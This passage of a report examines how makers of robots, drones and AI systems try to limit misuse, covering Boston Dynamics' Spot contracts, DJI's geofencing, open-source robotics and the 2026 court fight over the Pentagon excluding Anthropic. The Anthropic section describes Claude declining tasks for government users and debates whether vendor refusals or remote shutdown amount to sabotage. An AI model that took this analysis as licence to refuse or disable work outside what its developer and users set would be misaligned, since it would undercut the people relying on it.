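Some of the other grounds for ending the licence fit police work badly. One is using the robot for an "ultra-hazardous" purpose, which the terms elsewhere describe as an activity where a malfunction could reasonably be expected to cause severe injury or death. Handling a live bomb seems to meet that description, yet Boston Dynamics promotes Spot for inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs. Another clause says that customers do ultra-hazardous work at their own risk, which suggests that such work is allowed. The licence also ends after "unstructured use" in a home, and a SWAT team searching a gunman's house comes close to that.

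Boston Dynamics presumably doesn't want to switch off its police customers' robots for doing what it sold them to do. It probably had families in mind when it wrote the rule about homes. But a customer accused of breaking the weapons rule could point to these clauses and argue that the company doesn't mean everything in its contract. Under the terms, though, the company keeps its rights even if it has not enforced them in the past.

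The company can't tighten the terms of a completed sale on its own, since both sides have to agree in writing to any change. The sheriff's office also promises to follow the company's ethical principles, but these are on a web page that the company can edit, and the contract doesn't specify whether the office is bound by the version it saw or the latest one. A company that wants later versions to apply should put that in the contract, and expect careful buyers to refuse.

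### The use policy

American police and other public-safety customers must also adopt a use policy for Spot and publish it before the company delivers the first robot. The timing is sensible because the customer wants the robot and the company still has it.

But the contract requires very little of the policy, which "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization". A policy that let deputies use Spot for surveillance whenever they liked would meet the surveillance requirement. The company neither reserves a right to approve the policy nor promises to read it. It has more say over publicity, because the sheriff's office must review with the company a "communications strategy" for using the robot in public.

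The requirement is weak after delivery. The contract doesn't prevent the sheriff from rewriting the policy or oblige him to tell the company if he does. It doesn't list breaking the policy among the acts that automatically end the software licence, though a lawyer could argue that the licence depends on complying with the whole contract. Residents who think deputies have broken the policy generally can't sue under the contract because they aren't parties to it.

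Publishing the policy still has some value, because journalists and councillors can compare it with what deputies do. Publication would also have exposed the gap in New York, where the ban on arming the police robots appeared only in an internal guide. The requirement would probably not have stopped Seattle from relying on a policy it had written in 2023, before it bought its robot. The requirement doesn't apply to armies or foreign police, so Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry can use Spot without publishing anything.

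A company could also require the policy to ban weapons, to make deputies get a warrant before searching a home except in an emergency, and to stay in force for as long as the office has the robot. It could ask the office to promise 30 days' notice of any change. Some sheriffs would answer that voters should set the rules for police, not a manufacturer. That is a fair objection to a company that claims to speak for the public, but a company can also decide which police forces it wants as customers, and the sheriff can buy a different robot.

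Public-safety customers also agree to enrol in the company's basic course on safety and operation. The contract doesn't require anyone to pass it.

### Support and resale

The sheriff's Spot comes with a 12-month warranty, which a service plan can extend. Support gives the company a reason to stay in contact with the customer, and its engineers may notice an odd bracket or a bullet hole when a robot comes in for repair. Support also gives the customer a reason to follow the rules, at least while the robot needs parts.

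Four years later, the sheriff's office replaces the robot and sells the old one at a surplus auction. A private security firm buys it and uses it to frighten squatters out of a warehouse. The firm never agreed to the ban on intimidation, so Boston Dynamics can't easily sue it for breach of contract. The company's best argument is about the software. The sheriff's office had no right to transfer the licence, so the firm owns the robot but has no permission to run the program that makes it walk.

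The sale terms contain no general ban on reselling Spot. The only express limit on when or to whom a customer may resell applies to universities that received an academic discount, which must repay it or wait two years before selling the robot outside academia. That rule protects the company's prices but does little to prevent misuse. Requiring customers to tell the company about any resale and make the next owner accept the same terms would do more to prevent it.

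### Why leasing gives more control

Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the robot remains the company's property. The sheriff's office can't sublet it without written consent, and only people with adequate training may operate it. The company may inspect the robot during business hours after giving ten days' written notice. That notice gives the office time to hide signs of misuse, but the prospect of an inspection still gives it some reason to follow the terms. Buyers don't agree to such inspections.

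The company can also act sooner under a lease, because the customer is in default once the company receives "credible information" that the customer intends to break the law or an important term of the lease. After a sale, the licence ends automatically only when the customer uses the robot in a forbidden way or attempts an illegal or ultra-hazardous use.

If a customer defaults, Boston Dynamics can cancel the lease, demand the rent for the whole remaining term and take the robot back. The repossession clause is badly drafted. It allows the company to use its remedies "upon ten (10) days' written notice", but one of those remedies is to repossess the robot "without notice to Customer". A lawyer for the sheriff would insist on the ten days' notice. The company also claims the right to take the robot "with or without legal process", but American law lets owners recover leased goods without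 a court order only if they can do it peacefully, so the company would need an order if deputies objected.

The lease is weaker than the sale contract in some places. It has no clause that binds customers to the ethical principles or expressly lets the company disable the robot's functions. Its ban on weapons, intimidation and illegal use is much the same as the sale contract's.

A leased robot also goes back to the company when the customer no longer needs it. If Honolulu's police had leased their Spot for the pandemic instead of buying it, the robot would have gone back to Boston Dynamics before anyone had to find another use for it. New York's police could end their Digidog lease when residents and politicians objected, but they own the two Spots they bought later.

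A company that leases out its robots has to pay for each one upfront and wait for the rent. Police departments may also prefer to buy, because a one-off grant, like the one that paid for Seattle's Spot, suits a purchase better than years of rent. A company could let bomb squads choose between buying and leasing, and offer only leases to customers whose plans worry it, but those customers would probably notice the different treatment.

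### What the company can see

A maker can't act on misuse that it doesn't know about. Boston Dynamics' robot Spot records a lot, but under the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated in January 2026, customers control most of what reaches the company.

Service logs are the most revealing because they contain raw sensor data and can include pictures and sound. The customer decides whether to send them automatically or only when the company asks for them to solve a problem, and can exclude images. The company deletes the logs six months after receiving them if it no longer needs them.

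Spot also produces performance metrics, such as its serial number, how far it has walked, how often it has fallen and when it lost its connection. These contain no pictures or sound, and they go to the company whenever the robot or its tablet is online, though owners of the Enterprise version can turn them off. After a siege like the one in Hyannis, where a gunman knocked a Spot over twice, the metrics might show a short walk and two falls, much as they would if a robot had fallen down the stairs in a factory.

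Some customers run several Spots with Orbit, Boston Dynamics' fleet software. Orbit's cloud version can store inspection videos, site maps and the robots' operating history, which would tell the company far more about how customers use the robots. But the company promises not to look at this data without permission.

The sale terms let the company use log data to answer support requests and improve its products. They don't mention checking whether customers follow the rules, so a company that plans to use logs for that purpose should say so in the contract.

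Companies have good reasons not to watch customers more closely. If Boston Dynamics received live video from every police Spot, it would hold footage from inside people's homes, which a hacker or a government might want. Monitoring meant to limit police surveillance would then add surveillance by the company. A limited record, such as the date, type of job and payload, would be less intrusive, and an independent auditor could check it against the police log.

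Makers often learn about misuse from the press or from videos posted by the people responsible, so they are more likely to hear about stunts than secret operations. Nobody is likely to film a night patrol on a remote stretch of border, and the people the robot follows probably won't know who made it.

### Acting on a breach

Suppose Boston Dynamics learns that the sheriff's deputies have fitted a gun to their Spot. The table compares its options under the two contracts.

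| Response | If the office bought the robot | If the office leased the robot | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Always possible | Always possible | The deputies may have meant to break the rule |
| Ending support | Prohibited use voids the warranty | The company can cancel the lease | A robot can work for a long time without support |
| Disabling software | The contract allows it | The contract has no express right | It may work too late, or at a dangerous moment |
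| Taking the robot back | No right to do so | The contract allows it after a default | The office may refuse to hand it over |
| Lawsuit | The company can claim lost business | The company can also claim the remaining rent | It is slow and needs evidence |

Warnings are useful because many breaches are probably mistakes. A deputy may not know there are rules on intimidation, or may think a disrupter for destroying bombs is allowed. The sheriff also has a reason to heed a warning, since a letter from the manufacturer could embarrass him if it became public.

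Disabling a robot's software is the most powerful action a company can take against misuse after a sale, and the most dangerous. If the company switches off a robot while it is in a house with a gunman, an officer may have to go in. Giving notice first could lower this risk, but the misuse would continue in the meantime. Hackers could also target the remote shutdown system. An army will ask what happens if the maker's government changes sides, and may reasonably refuse to buy any robot that someone else can turn off.

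Civilian customers also object that companies increasingly use licences to restrict what people do with things they have bought. For that reason, Vice welcomed the idea that Boston Dynamics loses control of a Spot once it sells one. The sale terms partly justify the worry. Termination of the licence is immediate, without notice or appeal, and the company decides whether to disable the robot. A factory could lose a $100,000 machine because of a misleading video. A fairer contract would allow immediate shutdown only in cases involving weapons and give the customer a chance to reply in all others.

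A company can sue a buyer for breaching the contract, but a lawsuit rarely stops the breach in time. The sale terms send disputes to courts in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which is convenient for the company but will do little to deter a foreign army.

### The paintball gun

MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective, tested several of these powers when it put a paintball gun on a Spot in February 2021. The group had first approached Boston Dynamics some months earlier. Perry told Digital Trends that he had suggested a gallery show in which robots painted pictures, and that the artists called the idea interesting and "then they disappeared". When they came back with the plan for the gun, the company told them this was not something it wanted people to do with Spot.

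The artists at MSCHF had bought their robot outright, so Boston Dynamics couldn't take it back. Five days before the event, the company warned in a public statement that breaking its terms would void the warranty. Losing the warranty on a $74,500 robot mattered less to artists who wanted publicity than it would to a factory. MSCHF's programmer, Matt Rayfield, said that shutting the robot down would bring "a whole second wave of press".

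Perry said the company had no way to switch the robot off instantly. It could revoke the robot's licence, which would eventually stop it from working, because Spot connected periodically to the company's servers for updates. He also said it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms. The terms ban harming and intimidating people, but the gun was firing paint at works of art in an empty gallery. The current contract also bans using Spot "as a weapon", but a lawyer could dispute whether a paintball gun is one.

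The event went ahead and ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation. Given what Perry had said, an ordinary fault seems more likely than a shutdown. A lease might not have helped either, because ten days' notice would have run out after the event. The company might have been able to prevent the project only if it had learned of the plan before delivering the robot.

### DJI

DJI, a Chinese company with more than 90 percent of the world market for consumer drones in 2023, sells too many drones to question each buyer. It has tried to limit misuse through software and its dealers.

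In 2017 DJI reportedly created no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State fighters had been strapping bombs to commercial drones. According to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017), the company did this quietly, and outsiders noticed the zones in its software. Geofencing, in which software keeps a drone out of an area, can affect drones that people already own. But it applies to everyone in the area, including harmless users such as photographers.

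In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian vice prime minister, asked DJI to deactivate drones in Ukraine that people had bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DJI replied that it couldn't deactivate individual drones but could impose geofencing, according to the South China Morning Post. A geofence over Ukraine would have grounded Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones. In its reply, which DroneDJ (2022) published, DJI also wrote that its drones broadcast flight information to special receivers, that nobody could turn this off, and that this was another reason not to use them for military missions.

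The following month, DJI (2022) announced that it did not sell drones for military use or service any that it had identified as being in military use. Its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned to use the drones for military purposes, and DJI would drop any dealer who could not keep to this agreement. On 26 April it suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Fortune that the suspension was "not to make a statement about any country" (Gordon, 2022).

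DJI drones still reached the war after the halt. RFE/RL's *Chinese Drones Flow To Training Centers Linked To Russian War In Ukraine* reports that Molfar, a Ukrainian consultancy, identified ten Chinese firms linked to DJI that kept exporting to Russia until at least June 2023. Some of the Russian buyers openly trained soldiers on DJI drones. DJI replied that it and its subsidiaries had stopped all shipments to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Molfar couldn't establish how many drones were involved.

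In April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a DJI dealer in the United Arab Emirates, saying it had exported DJI products to Russia since the start of the war. DJI replied that it had not done business with Aeromotus since December 2022. That was about eight months after DJI had forbidden its dealers to sell to Russia or Ukraine, so either the dealer broke the rule for months or DJI was slow to act.

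Ukraine also kept buying. Its prime minister said in 2023 that the country was buying up to 60 percent of the world's production of the Mavic, DJI's small folding drone, according to RBC-Ukraine. Even if he exaggerated, he could not plausibly have said this if the halt had worked. Trade figures suggest that evading the halt cost Ukraine more than Russia. RFE/RL reports that Chinese firms sent Russia at least $14.5 million worth of drones directly in the first half of 2023, about 70 times what they sent Ukraine. Those figures cover all Chinese companies, not just DJI. Most of Ukraine's drones came through European intermediaries, who have to be paid. DJI treated the invader and the invaded country the same, but Russia seems to have found it easier to buy direct.

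In November 2022 DJI (2022) said that it "cannot influence" how people use its drones once they leave its control, but its no-fly zones did influence how people used them. DJI has since given up most of that influence by turning the zones into warnings, in Europe in 2024 and, according to DJI (2025), in the United States from January 2025. In November 2025 DJI (2025) announced the same change for all its remaining markets. Its reason is that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. That is reasonable for flights near airports, where police can find and fine the pilot, but much less so in a war.

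DJI's efforts did not satisfy the Pentagon either. It listed DJI as a Chinese military company in October 2022, but a US appeals court sent the case back to a lower court in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

### Open designs and free software

Researchers publish some of the most useful robot designs and programs for anyone to download, so there is no seller who could question a buyer. The only contract, if there is one, is a licence that few people read.

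*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes how the Robot Operating System, which its developers wrote for civilian use, now has a military version called ROS-M. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, a free program for flying small drones, in drones that crash into their targets. Islamic State has also combined commercial drones with free software. Righetti and Boulanin stress that military use is not necessarily misuse.

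They want researchers to keep publishing. Free software lets a small laboratory test its ideas without writing everything from scratch, and lets others check the results. They think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage, and instead propose teaching robotics students about misuse, rewarding researchers who assess risks, restricting access to the most dangerous material, and agreeing on uses that the field won't accept.

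The paper suggests a common method for assessing risk, which rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. Open software for a surgical robot might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving a low risk of 2, while software for flying drones might score 3 for each, giving 9. These scores are illustrative, but the paper also treats drone software as riskier, because it is ready to use and can do harm on a larger scale. The method is rough, because a very unlikely catastrophe scores 3, the same as a trivial misuse that is almost certain, and most people would worry more about the catastrophe.

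For high-risk software, Righetti and Boulanin suggest asking people to identify themselves and state their purpose before they can download it. Companies that make DNA to order already screen customers this way. Boston Dynamics asks its buyers similar questions, and the proposal would extend them to software that is free. A DNA company makes each order itself, so it can refuse the next one, but anyone approved to download a program can pass on perfect copies without involving the researcher. The check would still stop some people who lack the contacts or skill to get a copy elsewhere, and it would take honest users only a few minutes.

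A licence can also ban certain uses, and the ban can be legally enforceable even if nothing is sold. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled, in a dispute over free software for model railways, that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that researchers could deny updates to people who misuse their work, blacklist them or sue. They concede that the field's own rules may be too weak to hold people to account.

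Many programmers would also object because the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the most widely used, doesn't accept licences that forbid particular uses. A project that banned military use could lose contributors over this, and some of them might keep developing the last unrestricted version, which armies could still use for free.

Righetti and Boulanin also want a professional body to record real cases of misuse, including which technology people used and where. This might be their cheapest proposal, and it would help companies too. A firm that could see which payloads and resellers repeatedly appear in these cases would know what to ask its next buyer.

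A robotics company has to think about misuse before it publishes its walking software, because it can't take back the code later, even if it refuses to sell robots to an army.

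## When a government rejects a supplier's limits

A police department that dislikes the terms on a robot dog can buy a different one. The US government can do that too, but unlike an ordinary customer, it can also disregard some contract terms, order a company to put military work ahead of other customers' orders, or keep a company's products out of military systems.

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, because Anthropic would not drop two limits on how the military could use it. The lawsuits that followed are the main legal test so far of a supplier's limits. Although Claude is software, a robot maker with a rule against weapons could face many of the same arguments.

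### Terms that don't hold against a federal buyer

If a US Army unit bought a Spot and bolted a rifle to it, Boston Dynamics' terms would let the company end the software licence, disable the robot and sue in Massachusetts for lost business. Most of these remedies are doubtful against a federal buyer.

Federal law governs federal contracts, so a supplier would normally have to take its claim to the official who signed the contract, then to a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims. Officials can't promise to cover unlimited losses for a supplier, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not approved. Purchasing rules make such a promise unenforceable even if a government employee clicked "I agree".

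A supplier may be unable to shut down a robot remotely when an agency ignores its limits. Many agencies buy commercial products through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, whose standard terms forbid a supplier to revoke or suspend an agency's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the agreement has to bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. This is sensible for most purchases, since a software firm shouldn't be able to lock a veterans' hospital out of its records over an unpaid bill. But an agency that mounted a rifle on a robot against the supplier's terms could keep using it for a year or two while the dispute was settled.

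If the company ended the licence and the unit ran the software anyway, the company could claim money for the infringement, though perhaps not much, but couldn't get a court order to stop the use. The US Navy put 3D software from the German firm Bitmanagement on hundreds of thousands of computers without paying for most of the copies. The firm asked for far more, but after years of litigation it won $154,400 plus interest.

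Under these rules, an agency that accepted a ban on weapons and then armed the robot would still be breaking its contract, but the company would have lost its quickest remedies. The company could try to negotiate a right to disable the robot, though an official who buys equipment for soldiers has good reason to refuse.

### Orders a company can't refuse

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other work. Such orders are mostly routine, and the Pentagon gives priority to roughly 300,000 a year. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it periodically, so a company that receives such an order should first check that the power is still in force.

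The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders contain two exceptions that matter to robot makers. A company may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. Boston Dynamics could therefore refuse to build an armed Spot. It would have more trouble refusing an order for ordinary Spots that the Army planned to arm. The company could argue that its ban on weapons is one of its regular terms of sale, but the government would answer that this exception covers things like price and delivery. No court seems to have settled the point.

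It is also unclear whether the Act could force a company to change a product, for example by removing software that stops a robot from working with a gun on its back. Requiring engineers to write new code demands much more of a company than requiring it to move an order to the front of the queue.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that such surveillance violated basic rights.

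The dispute began after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that it raised concern that the company might disable its software.

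In the same month, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the government use a product for any purpose the law allows, and the supplier can't add its own limits. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs website, but the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the deadline.

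Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the government was threatening both to label Claude a security risk and to force Anthropic to supply it on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with the company. President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

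A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security. The government had never before publicly used one against an American company in this way. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011 and covers military procurement. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has its main provision at 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and applies across the federal government. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 9 March, Anthropic asked that court to review the designation under the 2018 law and sued in San Francisco over the use of the 2011 law and the wider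 bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. The government also made concessions at a hearing on Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients in April that the announcement of the ban had no legal effect. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

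In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, given it too little notice and gone beyond the 2011 law, which concerns sabotage and similar threats. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Her evidence included the fact that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would be unlikely to do with a real saboteur.

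Lin's order preserved the government's right to stop buying Claude and move to another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She also rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his authority.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The main dispute was over the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Claude had more than once declined requests from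 government users. On the judges' reading, the law therefore covered the company even if its intentions were good.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a word in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously" should cover only deliberate subversion through deception, and Anthropic had been open about its limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a related argument from the concerns Congress recorded when it passed the law.

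Henderson's reading seems to fit the wording better. If "manipulate" only means "control", any manufacturer that deliberately limits its product comes close to meeting the definition. The majority could reply that an agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the second requirement may not protect suppliers much, because the judges accepted a complete removal of Claude without requiring the Pentagon to look at each use of it.

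Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law, but they disagreed with her about why the government acted. They reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and still won Pentagon contracts, and that the Pentagon acted against it only after it refused the contract term. Hegseth had also complained about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but they said his post was still mainly about the refused term, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). For a robotics company, this means that publicly campaigning against armed robots is protected speech in both courts, but the D.C. Circuit does not treat refusing a contract term as speech.

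| Measure | Court | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the 2011 military law | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Lin struck it down; observers expected the government to appeal |
| Designation under the 2018 procurement law | D.C. Circuit | The court upheld it, and it remains in force |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin | Lin struck it down |
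| Trump's order to federal agencies | Judge Lin | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |

The 2018 designation bars Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them, but contractors may still use Claude for other customers. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a victory in that court would have come after the deadline.

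On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few, but they show that the full court is willing to overturn such rulings.

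### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, while nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also argues that if every supplier set its own limits, a commander planning a raid would have to know the terms of the drone maker, the map provider and the AI company, and might discover halfway through that one of them objected. The appeals court majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on should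 not control lawful uses.

Anthropic argues first that a supplier is free not to sell. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a government that dislikes a product's limits doesn't have to buy it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, called the limits "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "Veto" overstates their effect if the military can do the same job with another company's product. The word is more accurate when soldiers already rely on the product and have no time to replace it.

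Restricting the government to "lawful" uses also rules out less than it seems to. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. Privacy law leaves the government considerable room to buy and analyse personal data that companies have collected. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore relies partly on limits that its customer can change.

The two principles conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. Thayer accepted that a company could decline the work. They disagreed about what else the government may do to a company that says no, beyond choosing another supplier.

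The effect on contractors is a fair way to judge whether an exclusion is meant to protect the government or punish the supplier. If Palantir builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon depends on Claude even without buying it directly, so it has a good reason to exclude Claude from that system. It has no comparable reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write adverts for its civilian planes. Hegseth's February announcement would have barred that use too, which made it look like a punishment.

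Even the narrower exclusion can put pressure on the next supplier. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, also fears that the government could use the law to coerce suppliers, as it explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The association has an obvious interest, but a supplier with a large federal business would be reckless to ignore this risk.

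### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The contract language it published allows use "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit adds little to existing rules, though OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen it. After critics objected, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

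OpenAI relied more on how it supplied the model. It kept the model in its own cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved, and did not give the Pentagon a copy to run on its own machines. This resembles leasing a robot rather than selling it.

Google signed a classified deal in April 2026. According to press reports, the contract permits any lawful government purpose but states that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If these reports are accurate, Google's limits are closer to a statement of expectations than to enforceable conditions.

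Anthropic kept the firmest limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, while OpenAI kept weaker limits and some technical control. OpenAI's approach may have been better. But the Pentagon had just shown what it would do to a company that refused, so nobody knows what terms OpenAI could have got without that threat, or if other companies had also refused.

### What carries over to robots

The 2018 law covers software and devices with built-in information technology, so it can apply to robots. The heads of other federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, can also use this power, but a county sheriff cannot.

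Remote shutdown is the clearest problem for a robot maker. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and making military operations fail. Anthropic said it had no back door or "kill switch". Boston Dynamics would find that harder to say, because its sale terms reserve the right to disable Spot. An Army lawyer could argue that those terms are written notice that the company may disable the robot.

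Giving up remote shutdown would not remove the problem entirely. The judges answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Makers of legged robots also retrain and update their walking software. If an update made a quadruped refuse to walk when it detected a rifle on its back, the maker would regard this as a safety feature, but under the majority's reading it would look much like Claude declining a task. This argument applies less to a rule that exists only in the contract, though such a rule is easier to ignore.

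Once a product is used in classified work, its supplier can't easily check whether the customer is respecting its limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it has no way to control its models after deployment in classified settings. A robot on a secret mission would probably send its maker no data, because the army would keep it offline. A company that sells to classified programmes should assume that it will learn of misuse late or never.

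Asking questions can also be risky. The Pentagon counted the executive's question about Claude's use abroad among its reasons for excluding Anthropic. A robot maker should still ask how customers use its machines, but with a military customer it would be wise to agree in the contract who may ask questions, to whom and when, so that a question doesn't look like a threat to stop supply.

Other parts of the Anthropic dispute don't apply well to robots. The government said it feared restrictions inside Claude that it didn't know about, and nobody can list everything a language model will decline to do. But a soldier can find out in an afternoon whether Spot will carry a payload. The Army can also buy robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, so it depends far less on any one maker and has much less to gain from a dispute.

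That difference will shrink as robot makers put large AI models into their machines so that people can give them spoken instructions. Such a robot is subject to the model's limits and to the terms of the company that trained it. That company's legal troubles can also affect the robot's manufacturer. For example, a manufacturer that built Claude into a robot could not currently supply that robot for Pentagon systems, even if the manufacturer itself had no objection to any military use.

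A small robotics company would also find it hard to fight for as long as Anthropic has. By late November the case had been running for more than eight months, and Anthropic had a large legal team and supporting briefs from many outside groups. A company with 80 employees might lose its other government customers long before a judge heard its case. Such a company is therefore safer stating its limits before the first sale than adding them once soldiers depend on the robot, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling means that stating them openly does not guarantee protection.

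### China

Chinese companies have less room to refuse their own government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The defence mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and direct production in an emergency. China's administrative litigation law excludes lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, so a Chinese robot maker in Anthropic's position could not ask a judge to decide whether the defence ministry had exceeded its authority.

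The government seldom needs to compel companies. Local authorities often fund robotics companies, give them land and buy their first humanoids. UBTech's border contract shows how important such orders can be. A company that refused the police in one city might lose subsidies and customers in several others, without any official mentioning the intelligence law.

It is almost impossible to find out how often Chinese robot makers say no to the military. Unitree may have objected privately when soldiers appeared on Chinese television with an armed robot dog that looked like one of its models. But a Chinese company would take a serious risk by publicly accusing the army of breaking its terms, so Unitree's silence is not evidence that it agreed.

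State pressure can also restrict military use. In 2023 China banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes, a rule that is, as written, stricter than the one DJI sets for its dealers. The ban covers sales to foreign armies but not to the Chinese army. A Chinese firm's refusal to supply a foreign war may therefore be credible even when its refusal to supply the Chinese army would not be.

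American law also puts pressure on companies, as Anthropic found, but companies, even Chinese ones, can challenge the government in court. In March 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, and two months later the Pentagon agreed to drop the listing.

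## A worked case: ICE and the Boston Dynamics Spot

In August 2026 ICE, the US agency that arrests, detains and deports people who are in the country illegally, published a plan to buy Spot robots from Boston Dynamics. In May, after its staff objected, the company had dropped a sale of Spots that could set off flash-bang grenades. ICE's plan is harder to judge because ICE has not asked for weapons.

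### The order

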